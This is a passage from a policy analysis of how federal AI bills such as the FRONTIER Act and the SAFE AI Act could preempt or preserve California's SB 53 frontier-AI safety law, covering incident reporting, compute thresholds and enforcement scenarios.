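Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, or incident reporting. SB 53's frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports all fall within these areas, so California's best defense would be to argue that the obligations SB 53 imposes are not "new".

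If "new" means created after the federal act, California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not add to it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, uses this meaning when it describes the ban as a ban on passing new laws. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, the ban would also cover SB 53's existing requirements.

The sponsors intended the broader result. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the ban as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) promised a uniform national standard, which would be impossible if three different state laws stayed in force. A court would therefore probably accept the broader reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting one word.

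Even the narrower reading would stop California from keeping SB 53 current. If CDT recommended lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and the Legislature did so after the federal bill became law, the newly covered companies would face new state obligations, which the federal act would forbid. AB 1 would add embedded evaluators and shorter reporting deadlines, so it would have the same problem if Congress acted first.

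The federal option would be safer under the narrower reading. A company could argue that an OES designation creates a new obligation, because failing to meet a designated federal standard violates state law. OES could reply that the company chose that obligation and could return to California's original rules at any time.

#### Gaps in the federal rules

On the broader reading, the ban could take effect before some of the federal duties meant to replace SB 53. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, a company might have nowhere to send an ordinary incident report, and delays in filling the new post could make the gap longer. The 24-hour warning goes to law enforcement, so it would not depend on the new system.

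The federal compute threshold could also leave out dangerous models. The Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years but could only raise it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, but these are the main reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers train capable models with less compute. Only Congress could extend the federal duties to capable models that fell below the threshold.

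California might not be able to require incident reports for models below the federal threshold either. The ban on state incident-reporting rules applies to incidents involving "an AI model", with no minimum size. If a developer lost control of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, the federal act would not require a report to the Under Secretary, and California could not adopt a rule requiring one.

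California would have a better chance of requiring safety frameworks for smaller models. The ban on state disclosure rules refers to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. The state could argue that smaller models fall outside that part of the ban.

Courts might also strike down the federal duties but leave the ban on state rules in place. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties one to the other. Companies could challenge the federal publication rules under the First Amendment with much the same arguments they could use against SB 53. If they won, both the federal government and California might be unable to require frameworks. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the ban in any area where courts strike down the federal duties.

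#### What California would keep

California's Attorney General could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use. This would protect the state's access to information better than SB 53's own federal option does. But the reports would go to the Attorney General rather than OES, and the bill doesn't specify whether the two could share them.

California's Attorney General could also sue companies for breaking the federal rules, unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violations. California could help enforce the federal reporting duty without a designation by OES.

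The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. LawAI notes that experts agree "generally applicable" excludes laws that single out AI, but disagree about what else it means. SB 53 singles out AI developers, so this exception would not protect it. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI would have a good chance of continuing because it is based on a much older and broader law.

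SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they concern what employees can disclose, while the federal ban covers disclosures by developers. They would matter more under this bill than under the June draft, which itself banned retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the new bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

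### The November plan for a federal floor

Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, in publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier AI companies, and would let the federal government stop dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

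Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The sponsors had not yet published a bill, and their announcement gives no compute threshold, reporting deadline or definition of an incident.

It is therefore too early to judge whether the reporting duty would pass California's test. The sponsors will also need to write the clause on state law carefully. If it protected only "stronger" state laws, companies could argue that a state rule with a longer deadline no longer applied, even though they could easily meet both deadlines.

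### Three scenarios for SB 53

The table is based on the assumption that a federal ban or ceiling would cover all of SB 53's main duties and that a federal floor would leave them in place.

| Part of SB 53 | Ban with no federal duties | Federal ceiling with duties | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | California can't enforce the duty to publish them | Companies follow federal requirements instead | Companies must satisfy both laws |
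| Risk-assessment summaries | Companies can stop sending them to OES | Companies send them to a federal agency if federal law requires it | Companies still send them to OES |
| Incident reports | No general duty to report to either government | Companies report under federal rules | Companies report to both governments unless OES accepts the federal report |
| Federal-standard clause | No state duty left to replace | No state duty left to replace | OES can let companies file only the federal report |
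| Yearly review | CDT can advise, but California can't enforce any changes | CDT can advise and point out gaps to Congress, but California can't fill them | The Legislature can act on CDT's advice |

CDT's review would probably survive a ban or a ceiling because a report to the Legislature places no duty on any company. But the review would have little immediate use if California could not enforce the definitions under review. It would be more useful under a temporary ban, since legislators could prepare amendments to take effect when the ban expired.

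The federal-standard clause would be most clearly useful if Congress set a federal floor. Suppose Congress adopts the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule as a floor, and a developer discovers on March 1 that it has lost control of a model and that someone is injured. The developer would have to report to the federal agency by March 4 and to OES by March 16. If OES had designated the federal rule and the developer had opted in, the developer would only have to file the federal report.

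A large frontier developer with four such incidents in a year would file four reports instead of eight. It would still have to meet California's separate duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, though one framework could satisfy both laws if it covered everything each required.

The federal deference clause would become harder to use if California made its own rules stricter. With AB 1's 24-hour deadline, for example, OES probably could not designate the federal 72-hour rule, so companies would have to file twice. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a short notice to California within 24 hours and accepting the federal report for everything else.

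### The argument over a national standard

Supporters of a single national rule want to avoid what the White House calls "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The risks also cross state lines, since a model trained in California could help an attacker in Ohio, which may have no frontier AI law of its own. Trahan's office argues that the protections in SB 53 and similar laws "can be better implemented at the federal level".

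Trahan's office also answers people who distrust federal enforcement by describing the June draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", because state attorneys general could sue if the federal government did not. This is the best version of the argument, since the draft would extend the same protections to the whole country without relying on one agency to enforce them.

But Congress could do this without stopping states from demanding more. A federal floor would protect people in Ohio, and Congress could still let state attorneys general enforce it. A ceiling would also protect companies against stricter states. That has some value, especially if states set incompatible deadlines or definitions, but the patchwork of state laws is still small. The sponsors' list of frontier laws includes only those of California, New York and Illinois, which are similar enough for a company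 to reuse much of its work.

Defenders of state authority worry more about what happens after Congress acts. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn existing state protections "into a federal ceiling". He said state lawmakers have been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress has stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

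California legislators introduced AB 1 within five months of learning about the Hugging Face hack, while federal officials had still not finished the CIRCIA rule after more than four years. A federal ceiling would make companies and the public depend on the slower government to correct mistakes.

One argument for the federal bills is that they offer some things state laws can't. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model nationwide, and its reporting rules are stricter than SB 53's. California's laws can also shape how companies behave across the country, although voters elsewhere had no say in them. And Congress may not impose strong federal duties on companies unless they get some protection from state rules.

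That trade would be easier to defend if the ban on state laws were no wider than the federal duties that replaced them. Congress could delay the ban until the federal reporting system works, let states regulate smaller models, and let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date, but Congress could also restore the three-year limit from the June draft, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to "remain engaged on this issue".

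### After the November midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard.

The FRONTIER Act will die when the current Congress ends on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would need support from a House with a Democratic majority. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

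The new majority probably makes Congress less likely to ban state AI laws without imposing federal duties, but it doesn't guarantee a federal floor that states can exceed. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will almost certainly need some Republican support, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass. His administration has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer will therefore have to persuade at least some supporters of preemption to accept a law that lets California go further.
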